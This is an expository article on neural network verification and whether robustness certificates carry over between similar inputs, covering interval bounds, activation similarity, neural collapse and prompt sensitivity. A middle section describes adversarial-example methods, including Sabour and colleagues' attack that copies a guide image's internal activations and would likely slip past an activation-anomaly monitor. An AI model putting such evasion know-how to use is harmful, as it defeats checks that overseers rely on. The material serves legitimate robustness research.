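# Transferring neural network verification results between similar inputs

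## What a verification result says about one input

Neural network verification proves mathematically that a trained neural network behaves as required on every input in a given set, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tries. The field descends from program verification, which proves theorems about ordinary software, but its aims are narrower. Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat, so nobody can prove that a network does it correctly. Researchers instead prove weaker properties, most often robustness, which means that a small change to an input does not change the network's answer. Trained networks often lack this property and misclassify inputs that have been altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Such inputs are called adversarial examples.

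A typical verification result covers a small neighbourhood of one input, such as one photograph of a stop sign. A second photograph of the same sign usually lies outside that neighbourhood, so an ordinary verifier starts from scratch. Research on transfer investigates whether the first result, or the computation that produced it, can be reused for the second photograph.

### Networks, regions and certificates

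A feed-forward network passes a vector of numbers through a sequence of layers. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues, 2022) uses the standard form, in which each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix, adds a constant vector, and replaces every negative entry of the result with zero. The last step applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Each entry belongs to one neuron. The value before the ReLU is the neuron's pre-activation, and the vector of values after it is the layer's activation for that input. A classifier outputs one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the gap between the two highest scores.

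A network N can be split after any layer k into F, the first k layers, and R, the remaining layers, so that N(x) = R(F(x)), where F(x) is the activation at layer k. Because R is itself a smaller network, a verifier can check what R does to a whole set of activations without identifying the inputs that produced them, and proof reuse depends on this.

The usual region around an input x is the ε-ball, the set of all points within distance ε of x. Distance needs a norm, and the commonest choice is the ℓ∞ norm, which takes the largest change in any single coordinate. On an image with ε = 8/255, every pixel value may move up or down by at most 8 of its 255 brightness steps, all of them independently. Local robustness is the property that the network gives the same class to every point in the stated region:

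for every z in the region around x, class(N(z)) = class(N(x)).

A certificate is a verified statement that a property, such as local robustness, holds at every point in a stated region. It does not guarantee that the predicted class is correct. A network that classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign throughout the region is still locally robust there. Researchers therefore also report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies.

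### Sound and complete verifiers

A sound verifier never certifies a false property. Given enough time, a complete verifier also finds either a certificate or a valid adversarial example for every input (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017, *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*). An incomplete verifier answers "true" or "unknown", and "unknown" may mean either that the property fails or that the method was too coarse. In practice, a complete verifier with a time limit also leaves some queries open. Some incomplete verifiers are probabilistic and may wrongly answer "true" with a very low probability, typically 0.01 per cent, so they are not strictly sound (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024, *NLP Verification*).

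Complete verifiers must solve an NP-complete problem, and every known algorithm for it takes exponential time in the worst case. *Fast and Complete*, a 2020 paper on complete verification, frames the task as showing that some output f(x) is at least zero throughout a region. Often the verifier doesn't need the exact minimum of f, because any sound lower bound of zero or more proves the property, however far below the minimum it lies. For robustness, f is the predicted class's score minus a rival's, and the verifier repeats the check for each rival.

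Verification software can give wrong answers even when its algorithm has been proved sound. The proofs usually assume real numbers, whereas computers round. Albarghouthi mentions work showing that a network verified in real arithmetic may not be robust when its bit-level behaviour is considered. The software can also have bugs. In their report on the field's annual competition, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) count 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, as incorrect or lacking the required counterexample, and one from the winner, α,β-CROWN. If an old certificate is wrong, any scheme that reuses it inherits the error.

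### Interval propagation

The simplest sound method replaces each pixel and neuron value with an interval. The verifier starts with the range that the ε-ball allows for each pixel, then computes bounds on each neuron's value, layer by layer. The intervals for one layer form a box, the simplest kind of abstract state. An abstract state is a shape that encloses every activation that inputs in the ε-ball can produce at a given layer.

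Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give the rule in a convenient form. Describe a box by its centre μ and its radius r in each coordinate. A layer with matrix W and constant vector b turns them into

new centre = Wμ + b, new radius = |W|r,

where |W| is W with all its minus signs removed. A negative weight swaps the ends of an interval but cannot shrink it, which is why the radius uses absolute values. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so its effect on an interval [l, u] is just [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

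The example network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two classes, A and B. The input is x = (0.6, 0.4), and ε is 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm. The letter z denotes pre-activations, and a denotes activations.

| Quantity | Formula | Value at x | Interval over the ε-ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | input | 0.6 | [0.5, 0.7] |
| x₂ | input | 0.4 | [0.3, 0.5] |
| z₁ | x₁ + x₂ | 1.0 | [0.8, 1.2] |
| z₂ | x₁ − x₂ − 0.1 | 0.1 | [−0.1, 0.3] |
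| a₁ | max(0, z₁) | 1.0 | [0.8, 1.2] |
| a₂ | max(0, z₂) | 0.1 | [0, 0.3] |
| score A | 2a₁ − a₂ | 1.9 | [1.3, 2.4] |
| score B | a₁ + a₂ | 1.1 | [0.8, 1.5] |
| A minus B | a₁ − 2a₂ | 0.8 | [0.2, 1.2] |

At x itself the network answers A, with a margin of 0.8. Comparing the lowest possible score for A over the ball with the highest possible score for B doesn't prove that A wins throughout, because 1.3 is less than 1.5. This comparison treats the two scores as if they could vary separately, although both depend on the same a₁ and a₂. Gowal and colleagues avoid part of this loss of precision by folding the comparison into the last layer. Subtracting the formulas first gives A − B = a₁ − 2a₂, whose lowest value over the hidden box is 0.8 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.2. Because this is positive, it is a certificate that the network assigns class A to every input in the ball, that is, every input with x₁ between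 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5.

Over the ball, the first hidden neuron's pre-activation stays between 0.8 and 1.2, so its ReLU passes the value through unchanged for every input. This neuron is stable. A neuron whose interval lies wholly at or below zero is also stable, because its output is always zero. The second hidden neuron's interval runs from −0.1 to 0.3. It is unstable, because some inputs in the ball switch it on and others leave it off. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) identifies ReLU layers as the main source of imprecision when a verifier propagates abstract states. The verifier has to allow for both cases at each unstable neuron, and the resulting imprecision accumulates from layer to layer.

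Intervals also don't record which values can occur together. The bound of 0.2 combines a₁ = 0.8 with a₂ = 0.3, but the first value occurs only at the input (0.5, 0.3) and the second only at (0.7, 0.3). A box includes such impossible combinations because it contains every combination of values within its sides. They do no harm in a network this small, but over many layers they can make a verifier return "unknown" for a true property.

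Zonotopes fix much of this. A zonotope describes each neuron's value as a centre plus multiples of shared terms that range over [−1, 1], so two neurons that depend on the same input vary together. With the ReLU rule that Albarghouthi gives for zonotopes, the lower bound on A − B in the example rises from 0.2 to 0.4.

Mixed-integer programming, which is optimisation with some variables restricted to whole numbers, gives the exact answer. Tjeng and colleagues assign each unstable neuron a variable that is 0 when the neuron is off and 1 when it is on, and write everything else as linear constraints. A solver then searches the on/off combinations, of which there are up to 2ⁿ for n unstable neurons. The example has two combinations. A − B is at least 0.9 with the second neuron off and at least 0.4 with it on, so the true minimum is 0.4, which the zonotope bound happened to match.

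The leading tools of 2026 take an approach between these methods. They use graphics processors to propagate linear bounds, and when the bounds are too loose, they split the problem into smaller cases and compute new bounds for each.

### Why anyone wants to reuse a result

The alternative to transfer is to verify every input from scratch. This is often reasonable for small networks, but the computing time grows quickly for stronger ones. One benchmark in the 2026 competition came from six image classifiers trained to be certifiably robust. On 10,000 test images per classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of the 60,000 queries undecided. The worst of the six classifiers had 14.33 per cent undecided. Run one after another, the undecided queries alone would take nearly 35 days of machine time. Ladner and colleagues call complete verification "a major computational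 bottleneck" for further progress on such networks.

These queries are also simple, with only one ball per image. Suppose instead that an attacker may repaint any 2 × 2 square of pixels in an image from MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits. The square has 27 possible positions in each direction, or 729 in total, and Fischer and colleagues note that the existing approach needs a separate proof for each. The 10,000 images in the MNIST test set would need more than seven million proofs.

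Much of that work looks redundant, because each proof starts from scratch even when earlier proofs established something very similar. The test set contains only ten kinds of digit, so it has on the order of a thousand images of the numeral seven, many of them hard to tell apart at a glance. Successive frames from a car's camera are similarly alike. A system in use also receives inputs that nobody verified in advance, and there is no time to run a thousand-second query on each one.

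### The transfer argument

To see why a verification result might be reused, suppose a verifier has certified a network around an input x, and let x′ be a second input.

1. x and x′ are similar in meaning.
2. Inputs similar in meaning have nearby activations at some layer of the network.
3. The property verified for x holds at activations near those of x.

Therefore the result for x carries over to x′.

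The first premise is a human judgement, or the output of a measure that stands in for one. Two photographs of the same stop sign count as similar even if many of their pixels differ by far more than 8/255. The second is an empirical claim about trained networks. Fischer and colleagues report that when images have different pixels but similar content, such as two similar-looking handwritten digits, their activation vectors move closer together through the layers. They attribute this to the network distilling pixel values into concepts such as the identity of a digit. They only conjecture that the effect extends from single inputs to the regions that a verifier works with. The third premise concerns the part of the network after the cut, and it needs the most care.

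A certificate is a statement about a set, so it covers a new input only if someone shows that the input, or its activation, lies in that set. Calling the input "nearby" does not show this. Therefore, the argument as it stands is not a proof, even if all three premises are true in their everyday sense.

In the small network above, the new inputs (0.35, 0.65) and (0.85, 0.15) both differ from x by 0.25 in each coordinate, so both lie outside the certified ball and equally far from its centre. The activation of (0.35, 0.65) is (1.0, 0), which is inside the hidden box, where a₁ is between 0.8 and 1.2 and a₂ is between 0 and 0.3. The original proof showed that every point in that box leads to class A, so this input is also in class A, and the last layer needs no further analysis. The activation of (0.85, 0.15) is (1.0, 0.6), which is outside the box, and the network assigns this input to B by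 1.6 to 1.4. Checking whether an activation is in the box therefore distinguishes the two inputs, while measuring their distance from x does not. The check never wrongly certifies an input as class A, but it can miss inputs that the network does assign to A. For example, an activation of (1.0, 0.4) also leads to A but is outside the box, so the certificate does not cover it.

If a point x′ lies in the verified ball around x, the certificate establishes the class of x′. It does not show that x′ is robust with the same ε, because a ball of equal size around x′ extends beyond the ball around x. To certify x′ for that ε, the whole ball around x′, or its image at some later layer, must lie inside a verified set.

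"Transfer" can mean different things, with different guarantees. It can mean reusing the conclusion, so that x′ counts as verified because x was. This is sound when containment has been shown, and otherwise it is a guess, though perhaps a good one. It can also mean reusing proof effort. In that case x′ still gets its own valid proof, but the verifier takes part of it from earlier work. For example, the verifier can stop at an intermediate layer once the new abstract state fits inside a template, an abstract state from which the rest of the network is already verified. If no template fits, the verifier completes the proof as usual, so a failed match adds time but does not affect soundness. Das and colleagues found settings in which templates made verification slower overall.

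Lastly, verification results on a test set can estimate how often new inputs will be robust. Tjeng and colleagues determined the exact status of an MNIST classifier on its test images at ε = 0.1. An adversarial example existed for 4.38 per cent of the images, and the other 95.62 per cent were certified robust. If new digits come from the same source as the test set, about 95 or 96 in every hundred should be robust at that radius. This estimate is useful for deciding whether to deploy the classifier, but it doesn't certify any particular new digit, however closely that digit resembles one that passed.

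## Evidence that similar inputs produce similar activations

The second premise of the transfer argument is that inputs with similar meanings have nearby activations at some layer. Testing it requires a measure of similarity between inputs and a measure of distance between activations. There are several of each, and the result can depend on which ones the researcher chooses.

### What counts as similar

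Human judgement is the natural standard for similarity, but it varies with context. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) give the example of a red circle, which can be more similar to a red square or to a blue circle depending on whether colour or shape matters at the moment. People can hold both senses of similarity in mind. Their judgements may also fail to behave like a distance, which is the same in both directions, because people may judge A more similar to B than B to A.

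Human judgements of similarity are also slow to collect, so researchers use substitutes. The crudest is to treat any two inputs with the same class label as similar, such as two images of a seven. This is easy to do with labelled data, but it counts a neat seven and a barely legible one as a perfect match.

Similarity can be defined more precisely using a known transformation that should preserve meaning, such as a rotation by up to two degrees. An input is similar to x if the transformation can turn x into it. The set of inputs produced by rotating x has an exact description, which a verifier can use. The corresponding transformation for text is paraphrase, and no formula generates all the paraphrases of a sentence.

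Perceptual scores compute a number from the two images. The structural similarity index, SSIM, slides a small window over both images and compares what it finds at each position:

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)].

Here μₓ and μᵧ are the mean brightness of the two windows, σₓ² and σᵧ² are their variances, σₓᵧ is their covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1, and the score for the whole image is the average of the window scores. Because the index compares windows at the same position, it handles shifts and warps badly.

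Zhang and colleagues propose learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), a score that feeds two images to a trained network and measures how far apart their activations are. Any network's internal vectors, or embeddings, can be used to measure similarity, for text as well as images. If the embeddings come from the network under verification, the second premise becomes true by definition, because "similar" then means "nearby in activation". The claim that inputs with nearby activations have similar content then needs evidence. If the embeddings come from a separate network, the premise remains a factual claim about how the two networks relate.

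A sharp photograph of a stop sign and a blurred copy of it show how far these standards can diverge.

| Standard | Verdict on the pair | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Same class | Similar | Both show a stop sign |
| Known transformation | Similar, if blurring is on the list | The copy is a blur of the original |
| Pixel distance (ℓ2) | Close | Most pixels change only a little |
| SSIM | Often close | Much of the local structure survives |
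| Distance between deep features | Far | Deep features react strongly to blur |
| Human judgement of appearance | Far | The blur is obvious |

The assessments of pixel distance, SSIM and deep features follow patterns that Zhang and colleagues report. Blur can greatly change how an image looks while barely changing its pixel values. When two images are close by SSIM but far apart in a deep network's features, at least one of them is generally blurred.

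Ordinary verification regions use pixel distance, which separates even images that look alike. In *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each MNIST test image to its closest neighbour. The closest pair was 0.33 apart, on a scale where black and white differ by 1, so balls of radius ε = 0.1 around any two test images do not touch. A result for one image can therefore cover another only if the two overlap inside the network.

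### Measuring distance between activations

Three common measures compare the activations of two inputs. Euclidean distance, also called ℓ2 distance, is the length of the difference between the two activation vectors. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, so it ignores their lengths. Hamming distance counts the neurons that differ between two activation patterns, which record whether each ReLU neuron is on or off.

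In the small network from the worked example, these measures can rank neighbours in opposite orders. The original input x = (0.6, 0.4) produced the activations (1.0, 0.1), so both neurons were on, and the network assigned it to class A.

| New input | Activation | Euclidean distance from x's activation | Cosine similarity | Hamming distance | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.35, 0.65) | (1.0, 0) | 0.1 | 0.995 | 1 | A |
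| (0.85, 0.15) | (1.0, 0.6) | 0.5 | 0.904 | 0 | B |

The neighbour that shares x's class is nearer to x by Euclidean distance and cosine, but the other neighbour is nearer by Hamming distance because both of its neurons are on, as they are for x. A neuron's output can grow a great deal without changing its on/off state. Two neurons give a very coarse pattern. In networks with hundreds of neurons, Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen find that similarity between on/off patterns is a fast and useful guide to which ε-balls lie close together.

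Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, answers a different question. It takes two whole sets of activations, for example those of the same thousand images at two layers, and measures whether the images are arranged in the same way in both. In its linear form, with one row per input and the column means subtracted from the matrices X and Y,

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. It does not change if someone multiplies every activation in one set by a constant, or adds the same vector to all of them. CKA can therefore equal 1 even if every activation in one set is far from its partner in the other. It cannot show that a particular x′ has an activation near that of x.

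### Tests against human judgement

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) gave an early demonstration with the image classifier AlexNet in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. For each of a handful of test photographs, they found the training photographs whose activations in the last hidden layer were nearest in Euclidean distance. These mostly showed the same kind of object, often in a different pose and with quite different pixels.

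This was an illustration and did not count failures. It also showed that nearby activations tended to mean similar content, which is the converse of the premise. A list of nearest neighbours contains only images whose activations were close together, so any similar photograph with a distant activation would be missing from it.

Zhang and colleagues compared deep features with 484,000 human judgements of image similarity. In their main test, a rater saw a patch of 64 × 64 pixels and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original. The distortions included noise, blur, shifts, compression and the outputs of image-processing networks. To compute the distance between two patches, the researchers took a network's activations at several layers, scaled the vector at each image position to length 1, and summed the squared differences, averaging over positions. The full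 LPIPS score also applies a learned weight to each channel, meaning each feature the layer computes at every position.

A distance measure's score on each judgement was the share of raters who made the same choice, so agreeing with four out of five raters scored 80 per cent. Guessing scores 50 per cent on average, and humans scored only 73.9 per cent because they do not fully agree with each other. Before any tuning on the judgements, distances from the networks AlexNet, SqueezeNet and VGG scored 68.9, 68.6 and 67.0 per cent, compared with 63.2 for pixel distance and 63.1 for SSIM. Deep features thus close about half of the gap between pixel distance and the human score. Networks with random weights did little better than the older measures, which suggests that the effect comes from training and not just architecture.

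Raters might have been choosing which aspect of the image to attend to, so the researchers ran a second test with a right answer. Raters saw two patches for one second each, with a quarter-second gap between them, and reported whether they were the same. Scores on the two tests correlated at 0.928 across the distance measures.

These results support the premise for a narrow kind of similarity. The researchers chose small patches partly to keep high-level meaning out of the judgements, and both candidates in each trial were distortions of the same original. The results therefore don't cover cases such as two photographs of one stop sign taken from different angles. The test also scores only whether a measure ranks the two candidates correctly, so a measure can score well even if it places both far from the original.

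Later work found weaknesses in deep-feature distance as a substitute for human vision. *A Loss Function for Generative Neural Networks Based on Watson's Perceptual Model* (2020) reports that deep networks match images well by content but underrate how much graphical artefacts bother people. It attributes this to training for object recognition, which rewards features that ignore distortion. This helps transfer, which relies on a classifier's activations ignoring irrelevant damage to the input. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) uses both human raters and LPIPS to judge whether images that a network represents alike also look alike. The two methods ranked the networks similarly, but their scores could differ widely. On one forced-choice test with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a VGG16 network scored 38.83 per cent with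 humans and 4.00 per cent with LPIPS. A fixed LPIPS threshold is therefore a poor way to define which inputs are similar enough for transfer.

### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) found striking evidence that activations cluster by meaning, counting images as similar if they share a class label. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, they studied what happens when training continues after a network already classifies almost every training image correctly. They trained 480 networks, using seven image datasets and three families of architecture, and recorded the last-layer activations of the training images as training went on.

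The activations of each class moved closer to their class mean, the average activation for that class. The class means moved towards a symmetrical arrangement, with equal distances from the overall mean and equal angles between every pair. The weights of the final classifier lined up with these means, and the network came to choose the class whose mean was nearest to the input's activation. Papyan and colleagues call this process neural collapse.

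A simple way to measure the gathering is to divide the spread within classes by the spread between them:

spread ratio = average of ‖h − μ_c‖² / average of ‖μ_c − μ_G‖²,

where h is the activation of an image in class c, μ_c is that class's mean and μ_G is the mean of all the class means. The original paper uses a refined version, Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C. Here Σ_W and Σ_B are the covariance matrices within and between classes, C is the number of classes, Tr sums a matrix's diagonal, and the dagger marks a pseudo-inverse, which does the job of division for matrices that have no ordinary inverse. This version gives most weight to spread in directions where the class means lie close together, since that is where spread can cause confusion.

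If collapse were complete, any two training images of the same class, such as two sevens, would have identical last-layer activations. How close real networks come to this depends on the task. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) puts the ratio of within-class to between-class spread in the original results at about 0.0001 on MNIST but above 1 on a reduced version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Papyan and colleagues used no data augmentation, the common practice of adding altered copies of images to the training set. Augmentation increases the variation within each class and so works against collapse.

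A bigger problem for transfer is that these measurements use images the network was trained on, whereas reuse matters most for images it has never seen. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, tested for collapse on both. They often found it on training images, but not always. With VGG networks on CIFAR-10, for example, the spread on training images did not become negligible. They found that collapse did not occur on test images.

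They also explain why nobody should expect full collapse on new images. If a network trained on just ten images sent every new image to the point for its correct class, anyone could read the best possible classification off its activations. Even a weaker condition, that every new image lands on one of the class points, right or wrong, would require the network to map a continuous range of images to a few exact points.

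Hui and colleagues found that larger training sets made the activations of test images cluster more tightly and those of training images less tightly. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) proves a bound on the gap between the within-class variance of the training images and that of the whole population. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n_c, where n_c is the number of training examples in class c, so a hundred times as much data makes it ten times tighter. The gap can still be substantial at any given training set size.

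Papyan and colleagues found that, as training went on, the network's classifications of test images agreed more often with a rule that picks the class with the nearest mean activation, using means computed from the training images. This agreement only requires a test image's activation to be nearer to the mean of the class the network picks than to any other class mean. The activation can still be far from that of any particular verified image.

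### Whether activations grow closer with depth

Fischer and colleagues claim that similar images move closer together through the layers, which is a stronger form of the premise. They offer this as one of two explanations for why one proof's abstract state so often contains another's at deeper layers. They describe the effect using Euclidean distance and cite Krizhevsky and colleagues (2012) and a 2013 paper on the odd properties of neural networks, but they give no table of distances of their own. Neither cited paper measures whether the distance between similar images shrinks from layer to layer. Krizhevsky and colleagues compared images only at the last hidden layer, so their result cannot show a trend.

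In the first experiment of *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched held-out images for those that most strongly activated a chosen neuron. On MNIST, the top images shared visible features, such as a rounded upper stroke. Random combinations of neurons gave groups that looked just as coherent, so the researchers concluded that meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole rather than in individual neurons. This supports the idea that directions in activation space correspond to content, but the experiment did not measure distances between pairs of similar images or compare successive layers.

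The other main result of "Intriguing properties of neural networks", the discovery of adversarial examples, is if anything evidence against similar inputs producing similar activations. To look for the source of this instability, the paper calculates upper bounds, called Lipschitz constants, on how much each of AlexNet's eight layers can stretch the distance between two inputs. The bounds range from 2.75 to 11, whereas a bound below 1 would have proved that a layer always brings inputs closer together. Multiplied together, they allow a stretch of nearly 800,000 times, leaving aside the network's normalisation steps. These bounds don't prove that similar images move apart, because they describe the worst case that the calculation can't exclude, but they also provide no evidence that similar images move together.

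Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen make a similar claim about inputs that the network assigns to the same class. They base this on the information bottleneck principle, a theory that networks compress their input and discard details irrelevant to the answer. They add that the final outputs for such inputs are equivalent in the sense that they select the same class. However, equivalent outputs can still be far apart, such as scores of (2, 1) and (200, 1), which both select the first class.

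Better support comes from work on class separation, which tracks the spread ratio or a similar measure through the layers. Zarka, Guth and Mallat (2020), in *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks*, describe classifiers as progressively separating the classes around their means. *How deep is deep enough?* (2018) uses a score that is lower when classes are tighter and better separated, and finds that it drops steadily with depth, at least on simple datasets such as MNIST. The score also fell through tens of layers in networks trained on MNIST without class labels. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) plots the spread ratio for trained networks of several depths, with and without ReLUs, and finds that each layer reduces it by a roughly constant factor. The paper proves this kind of decay only for deep linear networks, which have no ReLUs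 and are easier to analyze. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) derives a law for these networks in which the total compression depends mainly on the number of layers divided by their width.

Whether variability within a class falls during training can depend on how it is measured. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) reports on networks with six hidden layers of 4,096 neurons each. In the last hidden layer, the usual measure of within-class spread fell by two to three orders of magnitude during training, while a topological measure of within-class variability, based on the shape of the cloud of activations, rose. The rise grew stronger with depth from the third hidden layer on, or from the fourth on the harder CIFAR-100 dataset.

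The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the one in the verification papers. Members of a class tend to get closer together with depth, relative to the distance between classes, at least in the training data of fairly simple tasks. The spread ratio averages over all members of a class, so it cannot show whether two nearly identical sevens end up closer than two very different ones. The ratio can also fall while Euclidean distances grow. Suppose two sevens are 2 units apart at an early layer, where the means for sevens and ones are 4 apart. At a later layer, the sevens are 6 apart and the means are 60 apart. The ratio of the distances has dropped from 0.5 to 0.1, although the sevens are now three times as far apart.

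### Why raw distances mean little

The units of activation distance are arbitrary. Multiplying all the weights and constants of one layer of a ReLU network by 0.1 and the weights of the next layer by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, because ReLU(0.1z) = 0.1 × ReLU(z). Every distance at the layer in between shrinks tenfold. Every input keeps its class, and every certificate still covers the same points because the templates at that layer shrink too. An experimenter who reported only the raw distances would conclude that similar inputs had moved much closer together. Dividing by the distance between class means removes this effect, because that distance shrinks by the same factor. Papyan and colleagues scale their measurements for a related reason, to make the spread comparable across stages of training.

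The distance between two activations, even in sensible units, doesn't determine whether the verified property still holds, because the remaining layers are more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others. In the small example network, the margin of class A over class B is a₁ − 2a₂, which is 0.8 at x's activation of (1.0, 0.1). Moving 0.5 units to (1.5, 0.1) raises the margin to 1.3, but moving the same distance to (1.0, 0.6) lowers it to −0.2, and the network outputs B. The distance therefore has to be compared with the margin and with how fast the margin can fall.

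### Language models

Papyan and colleagues studied only image classifiers, and their result may not extend to language models. Neural collapse appears when a network trains repeatedly on the same labelled examples until it fits them almost perfectly. Hui and colleagues point out that models trained on huge collections of internet text often complete less than one pass through the data. Such a model never fits its training set that closely, so it will not show collapse on it, though it may perform just as well as a model that does. Neural collapse is therefore no reason to expect a sentence and its paraphrase to produce the same activations.

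It is hard to test whether similar inputs produce nearby activations. A language model produces one activation vector per token (a word or piece of a word), so sentences of different lengths must first be reduced to comparable vectors, for instance by averaging over tokens. Paraphrases also tend to share words, which alone can bring their activations together. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" use the same words for different events, so a fair test needs pairs like these as controls, measured at the same layer as the paraphrases. Translations remove most of the shared vocabulary, but a high CKA score between languages doesn't show that their activations are close. If every French sentence's activation differed from its English counterpart's by the same large vector, the CKA score would be perfect, yet no French activation would fall inside a template built around its English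 equivalent.

### From averages to a single pair

Nearly all of these results are averages over many images, whereas a certificate has to hold for each input it covers. An average does limit how common exceptions can be. If a network has a spread ratio of 0.01 on its test set, and distances are scaled so that the average squared distance between a class mean and the overall mean is 1, then by Markov's inequality at most 1 per cent of the test images can have activations 1 unit or more from their own class mean. In a test set of 10,000, that still allows 100 images to be as far from their class mean as the class means typically are from the overall mean. The average doesn't identify these images, and a new input could be just as far from its class mean.

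The averages also cover only collected images, while a verifier has to account for every point in a region. Szegedy and colleagues found a misclassified near-copy of every image they tried. They suggest that such inputs may be so improbable that they almost never appear in a test set, yet lie close to virtually every image in it.

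## Where closeness of inputs and closeness of activations come apart

Averages over a test set can hide exceptions, and researchers can construct such exceptions deliberately. Some pairs of inputs look the same to a person but have very different activations. These pairs contradict the second premise, and a network that allows them is excessively sensitive. Other pairs differ in meaning but have almost the same activation. The premise is only that similar inputs have nearby activations, so these pairs don't contradict it, but they allow a certificate to cover inputs that nobody would call similar. A network that allows them is excessively invariant.

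### Images that look alike but have distant activations

Adversarial examples are the best-known sign of excessive sensitivity. Szegedy and colleagues found them by searching for the smallest change to an image that makes the network output a chosen wrong class. For 64 images classified by AlexNet, the average distortion was 0.0065 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 brightness steps.

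A change of class proves that the activations changed, but not by how much. If the original image had a small margin, a slight shift at the last hidden layer would be enough. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, therefore targeted the activations themselves. They took a source image and an unrelated guide image, and searched for an image I that solves

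minimise ‖F(I) − F(guide)‖² subject to ‖I − source‖∞ < δ,

where F is the network up to a chosen layer. The solution should look like the source but have an activation close to the guide's.

They set δ to 10 brightness steps, which kept the changes almost invisible. Most of their experiments used the last hidden layer of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet. In that layer, the distance between the altered image's activation and the guide's was on average 0.12 times the distance between the source's and the guide's. By the triangle inequality, the alteration had therefore moved the source's activation by at least 0.88 times that original distance on average. In a test with 100 random pairs, the network never gave the altered image the source's class, and in 95 cases it gave it the guide's class. In a similar test, 71 per cent of the altered images had the same three nearest neighbours as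 their guides. Their activations also looked statistically normal for natural images, so a monitor that flags unusual activations would probably miss them.

The researchers also compared which neurons were active before and after the change. The table gives the number of neurons active for both images as a share of those active for at least one.

| CaffeNet layer | Overlap with the source when the search copies a guide's activation | Overlap with the source when the search only changes the class |
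|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 78% | 94% |
| Third convolutional layer | 60% | 85% |
| Fifth convolutional layer | 33% | 70% |
| Last hidden layer | 12% | 39% |

In both columns, the activations of two nearly identical images become less alike with depth, whereas Fischer and colleagues describe the opposite for similar digits. The second column covers ordinary adversarial examples, which were found without trying to control the hidden layers. Even so, the altered images shared well under half of their active neurons with the source at the last hidden layer.

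Training may not be the main cause. When Sabour and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random orthonormal ones, the average distance ratio at the last hidden layer was again 0.12. Their method worked less reliably on low-resolution images and handwritten characters, where they sometimes had to allow changes large enough to leave visible traces of the guide. Much of the verification literature uses such images, from MNIST and CIFAR-10, so the effect may be weaker on the networks that are usually verified.

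Because of excessive sensitivity, a verified property may not transfer to a similar input. Suppose a verifier has certified a photograph of a car for changes of up to one brightness step. A copy altered by ten steps looks the same but lies outside the certified ball, and the network may classify it as a dog. Extending the certificate to the copy because the images look alike would then be a mistake. A containment check would prevent this mistake, because no sound template for the class "car" can contain an activation that leads to "dog". A certificate for changes of up to ten steps would also rule out such misclassifications for this photograph.

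### Rewording a prompt

Ordinary rewording can change a language model's output, even when nobody has searched for a damaging change. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes an evaluation of 20 models on 39 tasks, with more than 6.5 million test instances, in which paraphrasing the instructions changed both the models' scores and their ranking. It also reports that Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model, scored 9.38 per cent with its worst prompt and 45.48 percentage points more with its best. According to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), researchers have found that trivial changes, such as new labels for the answer options, can change models' answers more than 70 per cent of the time.

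Some of this variation could be chance, because language models can give different answers to the same prompt. *When Stability Fails* (2026) separates chance from the effect of wording. Models received the same genetic data with two similarly worded prompts, each asking for a ranked list of twenty genes. Some models produced nearly the same list for both prompts. Others produced lists that barely overlapped, even though repeating either prompt gave a highly stable list, so the difference came from the wording.

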